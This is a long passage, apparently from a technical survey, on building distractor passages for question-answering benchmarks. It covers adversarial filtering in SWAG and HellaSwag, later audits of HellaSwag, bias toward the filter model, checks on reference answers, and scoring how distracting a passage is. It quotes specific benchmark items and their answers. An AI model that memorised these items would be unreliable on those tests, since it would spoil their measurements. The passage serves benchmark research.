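If every candidate carries some trace of the generator that produced it, filtering cannot remove that trace by replacing one candidate with another. A builder whose discriminator's accuracy stays well above chance should therefore change the generator before running more rounds or generating more candidates.

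Filtering is also less effective on longer text. HellaSwag took some of its items from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and Zellers and colleagues tried endings of one, two and three sentences. After filtering, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35%, 40% and 50%, since longer text gives a generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. They chose the two-sentence endings, which averaged 41 tokens. Newer generators make fewer mistakes, but a distractor passage still gives a discriminator much more text to check for them than a sentence ending does.

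When endings were very short, filtering produced items that people also found hard. On HellaSwag's video captions, which averaged 13 tokens, filtering lowered BERT's score to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%, compared with 93.5% on the WikiHow items. Many of the short endings had presumably passed the filter because they were reasonable. Workers then checked the endings over several rounds, and new candidates replaced the ones they found realistic. This raised the human score on the captions to 94%, but BERT's score rose as well.

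In the finished test of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. Although BERT-Large was used to filter the candidates, it still did better than every other model tested, including GPT at 41.7%. Filtering against the strongest available model had made the test hard for weaker models too. Filtering against a weaker model worked less well. On WikiHow items that no person had checked, BERT-Large scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was the filter, compared with about 41% when BERT-Large was.

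### What later audits of HellaSwag found

HellaSwag became one of the most widely used tests of commonsense reasoning, so researchers have studied its distractors unusually closely. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 items in the benchmark's public validation set. On a sample of these items, human annotators mostly agreed with the model about as well as they did with each other.

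In 85.1% of the items, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible. One such ending recommended improving the color of a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The wrong endings had grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of items, while the correct ending had them in 24.1%, and this difference is itself a cue to the correct answer. In 8.0% of items, more than one ending was correct.

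Surge AI, a data company, had earlier found errors in 36% of a sample of 300 items. In one of its examples, about men playing lacrosse in a field, the reference answer has them running from side to side of the "ield", trying to score. Another option has them running around in a field playing lacrosse, which fits as well and has no typo.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used model judges to apply a 19-rule guide to writing exam questions, and every HellaSwag item broke several rules. This may partly reflect the sentence-completion format, so the 100% rate is weaker evidence about the distractors than the item-by-item labels. Benchmark builders can learn more from their finding that when earlier researchers replaced weak options with distractors written by language models, accuracy fell as intended but the new options introduced other flaws.

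Chizhov and colleagues also repeated the test of removing the context on ten newer models. About 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same without it. Many of these unchanged predictions were wrong, which suggests that the models had not simply memorized the answers. All ten models answered 18% of the questions correctly without the context. But the 68% average depends heavily on small models scored by the probability they give each ending. When OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters, saw all four options and chose one, only half of its predictions stayed the same.

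Adversarial filtering left many silly distractors in the test because it only ensured that BERT, as it stood in 2019, could not reliably separate them from real text. The ending with four kinds of vinyl stayed in because BERT did not detect its fault. Newer models detect the fault and can use it to rule the ending out. A filtered test therefore needs to be checked again whenever much stronger models arrive, even if no one has trained on it.

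### From endings to passages

In SWAG and HellaSwag, the discriminator and the reader have almost the same task. The discriminator is trained to pick out real text, and the reader has to pick the real ending out of four. An ending that the discriminator mistakes for real text is therefore likely to draw a wrong answer from the reader. This doesn't hold for passages, because the reader has to answer a question, and a passage can look exactly like a gold passage without offering any answer.

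A builder can still use SWAG's procedure to remove signs of how the passages were made. The gold passage replaces the real ending, the generated passages replace the wrong endings, and the split and replacement steps stay the same. But the builder should not give the discriminator the question. With the question, the discriminator could correctly reject an out-of-scope passage for being about the wrong year, and the filter would replace that passage with one that seems to answer the question better. Over many rounds, this would favor passages that contradict the gold passage or support the correct answer, and neither kind is a valid distractor.

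It is sometimes simpler to remove a difference between distractors and gold text at its source. Trivedi and colleagues drew MuSiQue's distractors from paragraphs that were gold for other questions, so there was no general difference for a discriminator to find. Yun and colleagues had a model rewrite the gold evidence along with the distractors. Training a discriminator afterwards can show whether any difference remains.

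After a style filter, the builder still has to find out whether the passages offer a wrong answer. *PrismRAG* combines the two concerns in a single loop. It was designed to produce training data, 2,589 examples in all, and not a benchmark. The loop works as follows:

1. A language model receives a question, its answer, the gold passage and, where relevant, the user's time and location. It picks out the names, places and dates that matter to the answer.
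2. It rewrites the question in a more open form, so that more than one answer could fit.
3. It changes the chosen details in the gold passage to produce a distractor that gives a different answer to the open question.
4. A second prompt asks for three scores from 1 to 5. Relevance is high if the distractor would answer the original question with one or two details left out. Distraction is high if someone who saw only the distractor would give a completely different answer. Format is high if its length, line breaks and tables match those of the gold passage.
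5. If the score is below 4, the model gets the rejected passage back with the reason for its rejection and writes another. The loop ends when a passage scores 4 or more, or after five rounds.

PrismRAG differs from SWAG mainly in that its critic returns the reason a passage failed. SWAG's generator gets no such feedback, so it has to produce 1,023 endings in advance, with no guarantee that enough are good. PrismRAG's generator can use the feedback, for example that a passage dropped the line breaks, to fix the problem in the next round, so it needs far fewer candidates. The feedback may also steer the generator toward whatever the critic accepts, which is a risk if the critic misses some kinds of flaws.

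The format score covers some of what a discriminator would check, and the distraction score covers some of what a test on readers would show, but a model generates both scores by rating the passage. No one trained a discriminator on the finished passages or measured how often they drew wrong answers. The evidence that the passages work is indirect and comes from a test of the whole training method on CRAG, a set of questions with web pages. The factuality score (the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones) was 39.2 with the distractor examples and 37.0 without them. This small gain can't show how hard an individual passage was. Anyone who uses the loop to build a benchmark should add a discriminator and measure how often each passage draws wrong answers.

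*Proof2Hybrid* (2025) deals with another weakness of filtering, which is that a filter rewards a distractor for being correct. It generates false mathematical statements, and several models each judge every statement several times. With m models and n judgments from each, it keeps a statement only if the number of "incorrect" verdicts is between two limits, k and k′, where

mn/2 < k ≤ k′ ≤ mn − 2

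With five models making four judgments each, for instance, the widest possible band would be 11 to 18 "false" verdicts out of 20. The filter discards statements with 19 or 20 because they are too obviously false, and those with 10 or fewer because they may be ambiguous or true.

The same band could work for passages if the models judged whether each one supports the reference answer or a competing answer. But it would limit how difficult the passages could be, because a sound distractor that misled most of the models would look the same as a flawed one and be discarded. A builder who wants the hardest items would have to have people review those passages instead.

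### Whether the filter's own relatives do worse

Choosing test items by a model's mistakes may make the test unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with AFLite, a lighter form of adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite because retraining a large model in every round takes a lot of computation. AFLite computes a numerical representation of each item once, then trains many simple linear classifiers on random parts of the data. It also needs no surplus of generated candidates, as *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) points out. AFLite removes whole items that are easy to predict, whereas SWAG's method keeps the item and replaces its wrong answers.

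Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite so that it trained only on training items and removed easy items from a separate test set. They ran it on four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the source of the representations. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of commonsense. They then scored fully trained versions of all 18 models on the items each filter left.

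Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa.

The filter also put other models built on the same pretrained model at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after a filter that shared its pretrained model. None rose, and nearly all fell, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking. The filter and the model being scored had been trained separately for the task but started from the same pretrained model, so leaving only the exact filter out of a ranking would not have removed the disadvantage.

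The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but strong filters disrupted this order on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter may favor some models over others, or may leave so few answerable items that all the scores bunch together. After the strongest filters, scores on MNLI and SNLI lay between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

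Newer evidence suggests that the bunching of scores explains much of the change in model rankings. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied MMLU-Pro, whose builders removed exam questions that more than four of eight models had answered correctly. Among 75 models, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order on the remaining original questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random selections of the same size. But among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than chance would produce.

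The exception was the Llama-2 family, which had held four of the eight votes. When Li added models descended from the panel's members, 36 pairs showed a clear reversal, and in every pair the model that lost its lead descended from Llama-2. Li could not separate the panel's effects from those of a later review, which had also removed some of MMLU-Pro's questions.

Li also shows why a panel member can't gain from its own vote if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a panel of four keeps an item if fewer than two members solve it. A member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item. In that case, the member either fails and has the item counted against it, or succeeds and gets no credit because the item is removed.

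This penalty shrinks as the panel grows. In simulations on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a panel member lost 4.07 points on a panel of eight models and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. A larger panel did not remove the further penalty for having models from the same family on it. In a separate comparison of eight-model panels, Li included four models from one family instead of one. Models from that family that were not on the panel lost another 0.66 points compared with similar models from other families. This loss is small compared with the rank losses that Phang and colleagues found when they used a single model as the filter.

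These studies filtered whole questions, so their numbers don't transfer directly to distractors, but the mechanism should carry over whenever builders use a model to choose the passages. If they keep the passages that mislead one model, that model will do worse on the finished test than an equally able model that makes different mistakes. AddSent is the clearest case of this problem, although its sentences also misled other models.

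### When a stronger model takes the test

A filter can also be too weak for later models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each question's four options in eight random orders, without the question. Ovcharov removed every item for which the model chose the correct option five or more times, along with a few that produced too few usable answers. This filter works like a discriminator, because the model can succeed only by noticing that the correct option looks different from the invented ones.

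Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. A model that always favors one position can beat 25% if the correct option is often there, so Ovcharov subtracted the score each model's position preferences alone would produce. That left GPT-5.6 with 26.5 points and Sonnet with 8.1. The other ten models not used in the filter gained at most 1.5 points from the content of the options.

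The items Haiku removed did have a real weakness, since eleven of the twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on them without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 could detect weaknesses that Haiku missed. BERT had beaten SWAG's stylistic filter in the same way eight years earlier. This suggests that a builder should use the strongest discriminator available and repeat the check when a stronger one appears.

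Models that chose the same options as Haiku more often also tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation between agreement and loss was 0.89 across all twelve models, but it fell to 0.58 without one small model that answered "A" to nearly everything and agreed with Haiku the least. Among the other eleven, GPT-5.6 had the lowest agreement with Haiku and the smallest loss.

Filtering can also go too far. When Ovcharov tried rewriting the wrong options instead of removing items, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, which is below chance. If the correct option now looks least likely, a model can learn to avoid whichever option looks best. Si and colleagues' retrained reader had learned a similar trick with AddSent's sentences. A discriminator's accuracy should therefore settle at chance, because pushing it lower creates a new cue.

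### Distance from the filter or room to improve

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the whole approach. If a test consists of items that one model got wrong, another model can do well by making fewer mistakes or by making different ones, because the test leaves out the items that would show its own mistakes. A developer could exploit this by training a model on none of the filter model's training data. Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering removes the items that test skills the filter model already has, so a new model could lack those skills and still score well.

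The experiments support part of this objection. Phang and colleagues found penalties for models related to the filter, as expected if a score partly measures how much a model differs from the filter. Ovcharov's correlation is also consistent with this, but GPT-5.6 was both the most capable model in that comparison and one of the least like Haiku, so the effects of capability and dissimilarity are hard to separate. On HellaSwag, the model that did the filtering still ranked first, which contradicts the strongest version of the objection.

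Benchmarks built without filtering can be too easy for current models. By 2021, models had approached or passed the human score on all nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests. The organizers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers to submit harder tasks but had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowdworkers on them.

A test on which every model does well needs many items to tell the models apart. Bowman and Dahl note that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as much data. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten human labels each would cost more than a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions. Filtering is a much cheaper way to leave models room to improve.

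Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually, and proposed that researchers then build a new version with the best generator and discriminator available. They would consider the task solved only when researchers could no longer do this. As they predicted, top language models now score above 95% on HellaSwag, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores. That is about the human score in 2019. Filtering only delayed saturation, and researchers kept using the old version long after BERT was no longer a strong discriminator.

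The objection about lost skills is weaker for distractor passages. SWAG's form of filtering replaces the wrong text and keeps the question, so an item that tests an easy skill stays in the benchmark with harder passages. The objection about distance still applies, because those passages reflect one model's weaknesses. A builder can reduce this problem by using filter models from several developers and scoring the finished test on models from other developers. Publishing scores on the unfiltered version also makes it easier to spot a model that does well only on the filtered one. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure a test's difficulty, and Li recommends reporting results for the panel's models and related models separately from those for other models.

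None of this helps with questions that people disagree on. Five people labeled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item was accepted only if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left items with lower average agreement. Some of these items may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabeled. The filter doesn't distinguish between them. If a model gives a sensible answer to a mislabeled item, the answer counts as a mistake and the item stays. Combining several filters would not solve this, since Phang and colleagues saw the same drop in agreement with every strong model they tried.

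## Checking that the correct answer still stands

A filter can't distinguish a hard item from a flawed one, so the builder has to check separately that the reference answer is still the only correct one.

A distractor can spoil an item in at least four ways. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask for the 2010 census population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, which is 2,091. Ohio has another Adams Township, in Coshocton County, which had 790 people.

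- The distractor contains the correct answer. A page on Clinton County that lists 2,091 is really a second gold passage.
- It makes a second answer correct. If the question named only "Adams Township, Ohio", the passage on Coshocton County would support 790 equally well.
- It contradicts the gold passage. A page giving 790 for the Clinton County township leaves the reader with two figures for one fact.
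- It is nonsense. A careless substitution might give the population as "March 13, 2018", which misleads nobody and makes the passage easy to recognize as altered.

A distractor passage that adds a second correct answer or introduces a contradiction makes an item look harder, because readers lose points for defensible responses. A builder who checks only whether scores fall will mistake these faults for effective distraction. A passage that leaks the answer makes the item easier.

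Leaked answers are common in search results. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, examined hard negatives in training data for search systems. For a question about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance, the gold passage says that Congress formally adopted it in 1942, and a supposed negative says that Congress officially recognized it on June 22, 1942.

Sometimes the fault lies in the question or the reference answer, and replacing the distractors would not fix it. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) found a question about yin and yang that several passages answered correctly in different senses. For a question about the establishment of professional ice hockey, the negative passage had the right year, 1917, and the gold passage had the wrong one, 1997.

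### From string matching to human review

The easiest check to run is a string match like WebQA's, extended to any known variants of the answer. It misses paraphrases and also rejects harmless passages in which the same string means something else, such as 1942 as the year of a battle.

An entailment model costs a little more. It judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. *Sieve and Sage* combines it with string matching. A language model first turns the question and answer into a reference sentence, for example that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world. The two checks then confirm that each generated distractor is of the intended type:

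| Type | Example | Contains the correct answer? | Contradicts the reference sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world | No | Yes |
| Negated | The Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial | For a question about where Iowa State's football coach came from: a Minnesota State player came from Lincoln, Nebraska | No | No |

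The first two types are contradicting passages, and the third is out of scope. The negated type is a poor distractor because a passage that denies the correct answer also contains it. On five sets of questions, changing one document in the context to a negated one raised an ordinary model's accuracy by 14 to 24 points. Conflicting documents lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and adversarial ones by 2 to 11. Some of these sets were very small, but each type of document changed accuracy in the same direction in all five.

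The entailment check can miss a second correct answer. If two people produced a film and the reference answer names one, a passage naming the other can pass because it neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts the reference sentence. The check also tests each passage separately, so it can't detect a problem that arises only when a reader combines two of them.

A language model used as a judge can take the whole question into account, but its verdicts are less reliable than they look. Choi and colleagues had two people label 500 pairs, each consisting of a question and a supposed negative, then compared their agreed labels with those of three Qwen3 models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.31 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The sample was deliberately difficult, since every question had at least one passage that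 the model had reclassified as an answer.

Out of up to ten negatives per question, the smallest judge model also flagged an average of 7.0 as containing some answer, while the largest flagged 3.8. A builder who relies on a judge that flags too many passages will discard good distractors, probably including the most misleading ones, since those look most like answers.

A judge can also make the mistake that a distractor is meant to provoke. In one example from *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, the question was which of two magazines, Latin Mass or Saveur, is a food magazine. GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines, such as Food & Wine, as answers.

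Judging may get harder as the context grows. In *Sieve and Sage*, GPT-4o was almost always right about how a gold document related to one other document. The paper reports much lower accuracy with five documents at once, but those results come from Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, so weaker judges may explain part of the drop. Checking each distractor against the gold passage separately is still a sensible first step.

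Wang and colleagues combined model judges with human review. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 screened all 1,100 candidate items. At least one model flagged 266 items, but both flagged only 91. A person then inspected every flagged item, kept 155, removed 64, and set aside 47 for revision or further checking. More than half of the flagged items were therefore false alarms, which is tolerable when a person makes the final decision, but a rule that automatically dropped every flagged item would have discarded all 155.

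Of the 64 removed items, 62 had problems with a changed condition, such as the release format of a film. In one candidate, the digital download of *Star Wars: The Last Jedi* came out on March 13, 2018, and the Blu-ray on March 27. Only 25 of the 100 candidates with a changed condition were included in the published dataset, and Wang and colleagues analyze them separately. Of the 1,000 candidates with a changed entity, time or place, 959 were kept. Changed conditions probably cause more problems because two conditions can hold at once, as with the "home" and "playoff" games in the previous example from Bhuiya and colleagues.

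Human review is the most expensive check, so most builders review only a sample. Bhuiya and colleagues, however, read every one of their riskier items and discarded about a tenth. Wang and colleagues had two people read each of 150 items from their finished set of 959, and 149 passed. In the remaining item, it was unclear whether the Jamie Elliott in the question was the James Harry Elliott in the passages. One failure in 150 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

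The audit checked only whether the passages followed the design. The annotators took the source facts as correct, so they would not have caught a wrong date like the one in the ice hockey example. Human judgment also has limits, since people answering AddSent items made careless mistakes and annotators disagreed more about the items that remained after strong filtering. A builder should therefore have at least two people review each sampled item and record where they disagree.

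### Five conditions for keeping a distractor

Yao and colleagues give a checklist for individual distractors in their July 2026 deep-search framework. One of their examples is a question about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2023. The distractor is the same company's report for the third quarter of 2022. They keep a distractor only if it meets five conditions:

1. It targets a fact on which the correct answer depends. The 2022 report does, because it gives a revenue figure.
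2. It differs from the gold evidence on a point that the question specifies, which here is the year.
3. It is plausible and would turn up in a similar search. A report from the same company easily qualifies.
4. Its record states the correct fact, the altered fact and the reason a reader can reject the passage. For this item, the record would give both figures and point to the reporting period.
5. Nothing in it reveals that it is synthetic or which document is correct.

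The condition about the question's wording does most to protect the correct answer, as with the edition year in the ISO question. The condition about the target excludes text that is only on the same topic. For the World Cup question, Yao and colleagues would reject a blog post about ticket sales.

They then have several models test each item with different parts of its context:

- With only the gold documents, the models must reach the reference answer.
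- With no documents, they must fail to reach it, so that memory is not enough.
- Each document labeled irrelevant, shown alone with the question, must not support the answer.
- The distractors, shown without the gold documents but with notes on what is wrong with them, must be tempting and still possible to reject.

None of these four tests combines the gold documents with the distractors. The notes state the correct fact, so they should expose a direct contradiction, but a second answer that depends on both a gold document and a distractor could pass all four tests. A fifth test, in which a judge checks the complete context for any other defensible answer, would close this gap.

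Three annotators audited 100 of the items that had passed. Yao and colleagues hid the notes, so the annotators had to find the reason for rejecting each distractor themselves. By majority vote, they judged every distractor valid in 96 items and 94 items usable overall. But they knew the reference answer and which documents were distractors. Their verdicts show that a reason for rejection was present, though a reader without the answer key might still fail to find it. The audit also left out rejected items, so it doesn't measure how many good ones the models had discarded.

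### A true and a false passage with the same lure

The dataset by Wang and colleagues pairs out-of-scope and contradicting passages that share a lure, so it shows how much more harm a contradicting passage does. It dates from October 2026 and has 959 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 400 concern state minimum wages, 367 have answers that depend on a time or place, and 192 concern different entities with the same name. Each question comes with three short passages. For the minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997, they are:

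- a gold passage that gives the wage on that date as $4.25
- a true passage that gives the wage on January 1, 1998, as $5.15
- a false passage that gives the wage on January 1, 1997, as $5.15

The false passage is a copy of the gold one with only the answer replaced. Wang and colleagues also made sure the true passage shared no more words with the question than the other two did, so word overlap alone would not make a model more likely to choose it.

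They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only the questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage. This left between 388 and 512 questions per model. When the gold passage was present, they counted only questions that the model also answered correctly with the gold passage alone, which excluded very few. The table shows how often the models switched to the lure, averaged over the six:

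| Passages in the context | True but out of scope (%) | False (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| With the gold passage, average of both orders | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| Gold passage first | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Misleading passage first | 1.4 | 38.1 |

Each passage is a single claim with an explicit date, place or name, which makes the reader's task easier. The near-zero rates for the true passage beside the gold one may therefore not hold elsewhere. In a long document, the detail that rules out the lure may be several pages away from the figure. Wang and colleagues did not test larger models or models that reason before answering, which might do better or worse.

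Given only the true passage, the models chose the lure 29.3% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. OLMo-2-13B chose it 72.8% of the time, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. The rate was also much higher for entities that share a name (73.6%) than for the questions about places from SituatedQA, an existing dataset (7.6%).

Some answers the models supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses. In a check on 200 items, Wang and colleagues required models to answer correctly under three orders of the options. The lure rate fell from 27.7% to 17.6% for the true passage alone, and from 71.1% to 57.9% for the false passage. The gap between the two passages remained, so guessing does not explain it.

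A model may choose the lure because it doesn't notice the wrong date or place. Wang and colleagues tested this on the same 200 items by asking, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the question. The models correctly accepted every gold passage and 96.0% of the false ones, which concern the right date or place. They recognized only 62.4% of the true passages as out of scope.

Recognizing that the true passage was inapplicable helped models avoid the lure, but they still chose it in an average of 20.3% of cases, compared with 66.1% when they had judged the passage applicable. OLMo-2-13B again raises the 20.3% average, which is about 12% without it. Because the models judged and answered in separate requests, a model may have noticed the mismatch in one and overlooked it in the other.

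Wang and colleagues also tried an instruction to use only applicable evidence, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence was missing or in conflict. With the true passage alone, the lure rate fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%.

The instruction is to abstain when no passage applies. But accuracy also fell when the answer was in the text, from 98.7% to 91.3% with the gold passage alone and from 98.8% to 93.8% with the gold and true passages together. A model can therefore have a lower lure rate because it answers less often. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, lures and abstentions together.

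### Whether contradictory passages test comprehension

Suppose a reader receives the gold and false passages about Nebraska. They give different minimum wages for January 1, 1997, and neither names a source. Even a reader who understands both perfectly can't tell which is right, and can only point out the disagreement, rely on memory or guess. The score then measures which passage the reader believes.

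The effect of order supports this argument. Putting the false passage first raised the lure rate from 3.9% to 38.1%, although the evidence was the same in both orders. The passages came after the question and options, so the first passage was also closest to the question. Whether being first or being closest mattered, many answers depended on the passages' position because their content could not settle the question.

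The same problem arises when models are told to use only applicable evidence. Under this instruction, a model should abstain when given the gold and false passages together and answer with the lure when given only the false passage, but the scoring key counts both responses as wrong. With both passages present, abstention rates under this instruction ranged from 7.2% for Qwen3-32B to 99.4% for Gemma-3-12B. An item whose correct response depends on the instructions can have a single reference answer only if the builder also fixes the instructions.

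The models had already answered these questions correctly from memory, so the numbers are still useful as a measure of how easily a false statement displaces something a model seems to know. That is relevant to misinformation, but a benchmark builder should not present it as a reading score.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed memory as a way out by using fictional people, places and organizations. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, with both values equally plausible. They presented each pair with and without named sources and measured how much the sources changed the model's choice:

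source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the value in table A. If P(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.70 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference is 0.20.

Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individual people and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. A separate test added the option "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when the tables have no sources. Most models still usually picked one of the two values. Qwen2.5-32B gave the added option an average probability of 59.4%, while OLMo-2-32B gave it only 0.2%. If a benchmark forced a choice between two such tables, models would score well when their default choice happened to match the answer key.

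*Sieve and Sage* takes the opposite approach. A small classifier first looks for misleading documents, and the system declines to answer if the classifier finds any. This makes sense when one document says the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building, another says Taipei 101 is, and nothing indicates which is correct.

Abstaining makes less sense with adversarial distractors, which are built not to contradict the reference answer. A passage about a Minnesota State player doesn't change the answer about Iowa State's coach, so a reader who refuses to answer has also failed. A comprehension test should count abstention as an error when the distractor doesn't bear on the question, and accept it when the passages contradict each other and offer no way to decide.

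The best reason to include contradictions is that real search results contain them, so a benchmark without them would leave out a skill that search-based systems need. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected Google results for a range of queries and had expert annotators identify the conflicts among them. It also defined how a model should respond to each type of conflict and found that models often failed to do so. If a benchmark includes contradictions, the reader must have some basis for deciding between them, and the builder should report the results separately from those for out-of-scope distractors.

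### What makes a conflict fair

The builder first has to establish that there is a conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has its model judge count opposite claims about a core fact and significantly different figures as conflicts, but not extra detail, different wording or compatible additions.

Some conflicts between studies disappear when the question is specific enough. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the abstracts of medical and biological studies. They call a conflict "apparent" if differences in the studies' conditions explain it, and they resolve it by adding the relevant condition to the question, such as a type of human cell. The study on other cells then becomes an out-of-scope distractor, and the correct answer still stands.

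If passages still conflict, the reader needs to see each one's source and publication date, and to know how to use these details. Yao and colleagues show the title, web address, site name and publication date of every document. A date resolves the conflict if the question asks for the figure in force on a certain day and the passages show when each figure applied. A later publication date alone doesn't, since a recent page may repeat an old mistake.

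A benchmark also needs a stated rule for which sources count as authoritative. The question can name the source, as in the item about FIFA's official statistics, or the instructions can rank sources. The instructions in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) rank official institutions, peer-reviewed journals and reputable encyclopedias first, and allow the label "misinformation" only when the retrieved documents provide a clear basis for it. Benchmark builders could apply the same standard by keeping a false passage only if something else in the context shows why the reader should distrust it.

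One distractor that Yao and colleagues recommend comes close to breaking this rule. It is a later repost that claims to update an official announcement but changes a key number, and a careful model should prefer the original. But real corrections also appear later. The item is fair if the repost visibly comes from an unofficial site and the question asks for the official figure. Without those two details, believing the update would be reasonable.

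The scoring method also has to account for the credibility of sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, gives every document equal weight. The paper acknowledges that the score therefore can't separate a dispute between credible sources from one caused by an unreliable website.

Even with good sources, experts may not agree on one answer. When studies truly disagreed, Zhang and colleagues had reviewers choose the better-supported conclusion, for example by preferring randomized trials to preliminary findings, and kept an item only if one conclusion was clearly stronger. Even when the eight models were given the type of conflict and instructions for handling it, they matched the reviewers' conclusions in only 4.10% to 33.85% of cases.

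An automated analysis attributed 69% of the failures to answers that did not commit to a main conclusion. The instructions required one, so it is fair to count these as errors. But the stronger models more often failed by choosing a conclusion that the evidence supported but the reviewers had not preferred, so some reference answers may not be the only defensible ones. Such an item needs a written reason for the preferred answer, and reviewers who have not seen that answer should be able to reach it from the same abstracts.

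A fair conflict can still contain a shortcut. The models in the study by Schuster and colleagues already favored government sources, so if the official page is right in every item, they can answer without much reading. The builder should include some items in which the official page covers the wrong year and a local newspaper covers the right one. The number of passages on each side should also vary, so that a reader can't succeed by following the majority.

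## Measuring how much harder distractors are than random passages

A distractor can leave the reference answer correct and still fail to mislead models, so the builder also has to measure its effect. One way is to give a model the question and the distractor without the gold passage and check whether it answers anyway. The other is to keep the gold passage and compare the model's accuracy with the distractor to its accuracy with a random passage in the same place. The first method takes little enough compute to rank thousands of candidates, but only the second measures how much harder the distractor makes the test.

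### Scoring a passage without the gold passage

Amiraz and colleagues built their distracting-effect score on the first method. The reader gets a question, one irrelevant passage and an instruction to answer only from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. Abstaining is always the right response, because they first discard any passage that contains the reference answer or that an entailment model judges to support it. For a question q and a passage p, the score is

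DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the reader gives to abstaining. Suppose the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born. Given a passage on the birth of his son Robert, a reader might abstain with probability 0.92, so the passage scores 0.08. Given a passage saying that Lincoln may have been born in 1807, it might abstain with probability 0.15, so that passage scores 0.85.

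Each passage needs only one pass through the reader model, because a program looks up the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" and the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

One of their real examples asks when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005, but a Wikipedia passage says that a later English dub reached the channel on September 29, 2007. The passage scored 1.00 with all seven models tested, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in its context.

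The score treats every answer as a sign of distraction, including a correct one. A model that can give Lincoln's date of birth without the passage may do so despite the instruction to abstain, which raises the passage's score. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so they use the score to rank passages for the same question. The score works for picking the best of several candidates but less well for comparing passages across questions, which they also do when they set fixed thresholds for "weak" and "hard". A model that is bad at abstaining causes a similar problem. Falcon-3-3B often answered no matter what the passage contained, so nearly every passage scored as distracting.

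A bigger limitation is that the score is measured without the gold passage. A model may accept a passage when it has nothing better but ignore it when the gold passage is also present, as models did with the true but out-of-scope passages in *MisleadQA*. A passage that flatly contradicts the gold passage will also score high, so a high score is not evidence that an item is valid.

### Eight sources compared

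Amiraz and colleagues used the score to compare eight sources of distractors on 4,700 questions from four datasets. Four of the sources search Wikipedia with a dense retriever, which turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The standard version searches with the question alone. The "answer-skewed" version first subtracts the vector of the correct answer:

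E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

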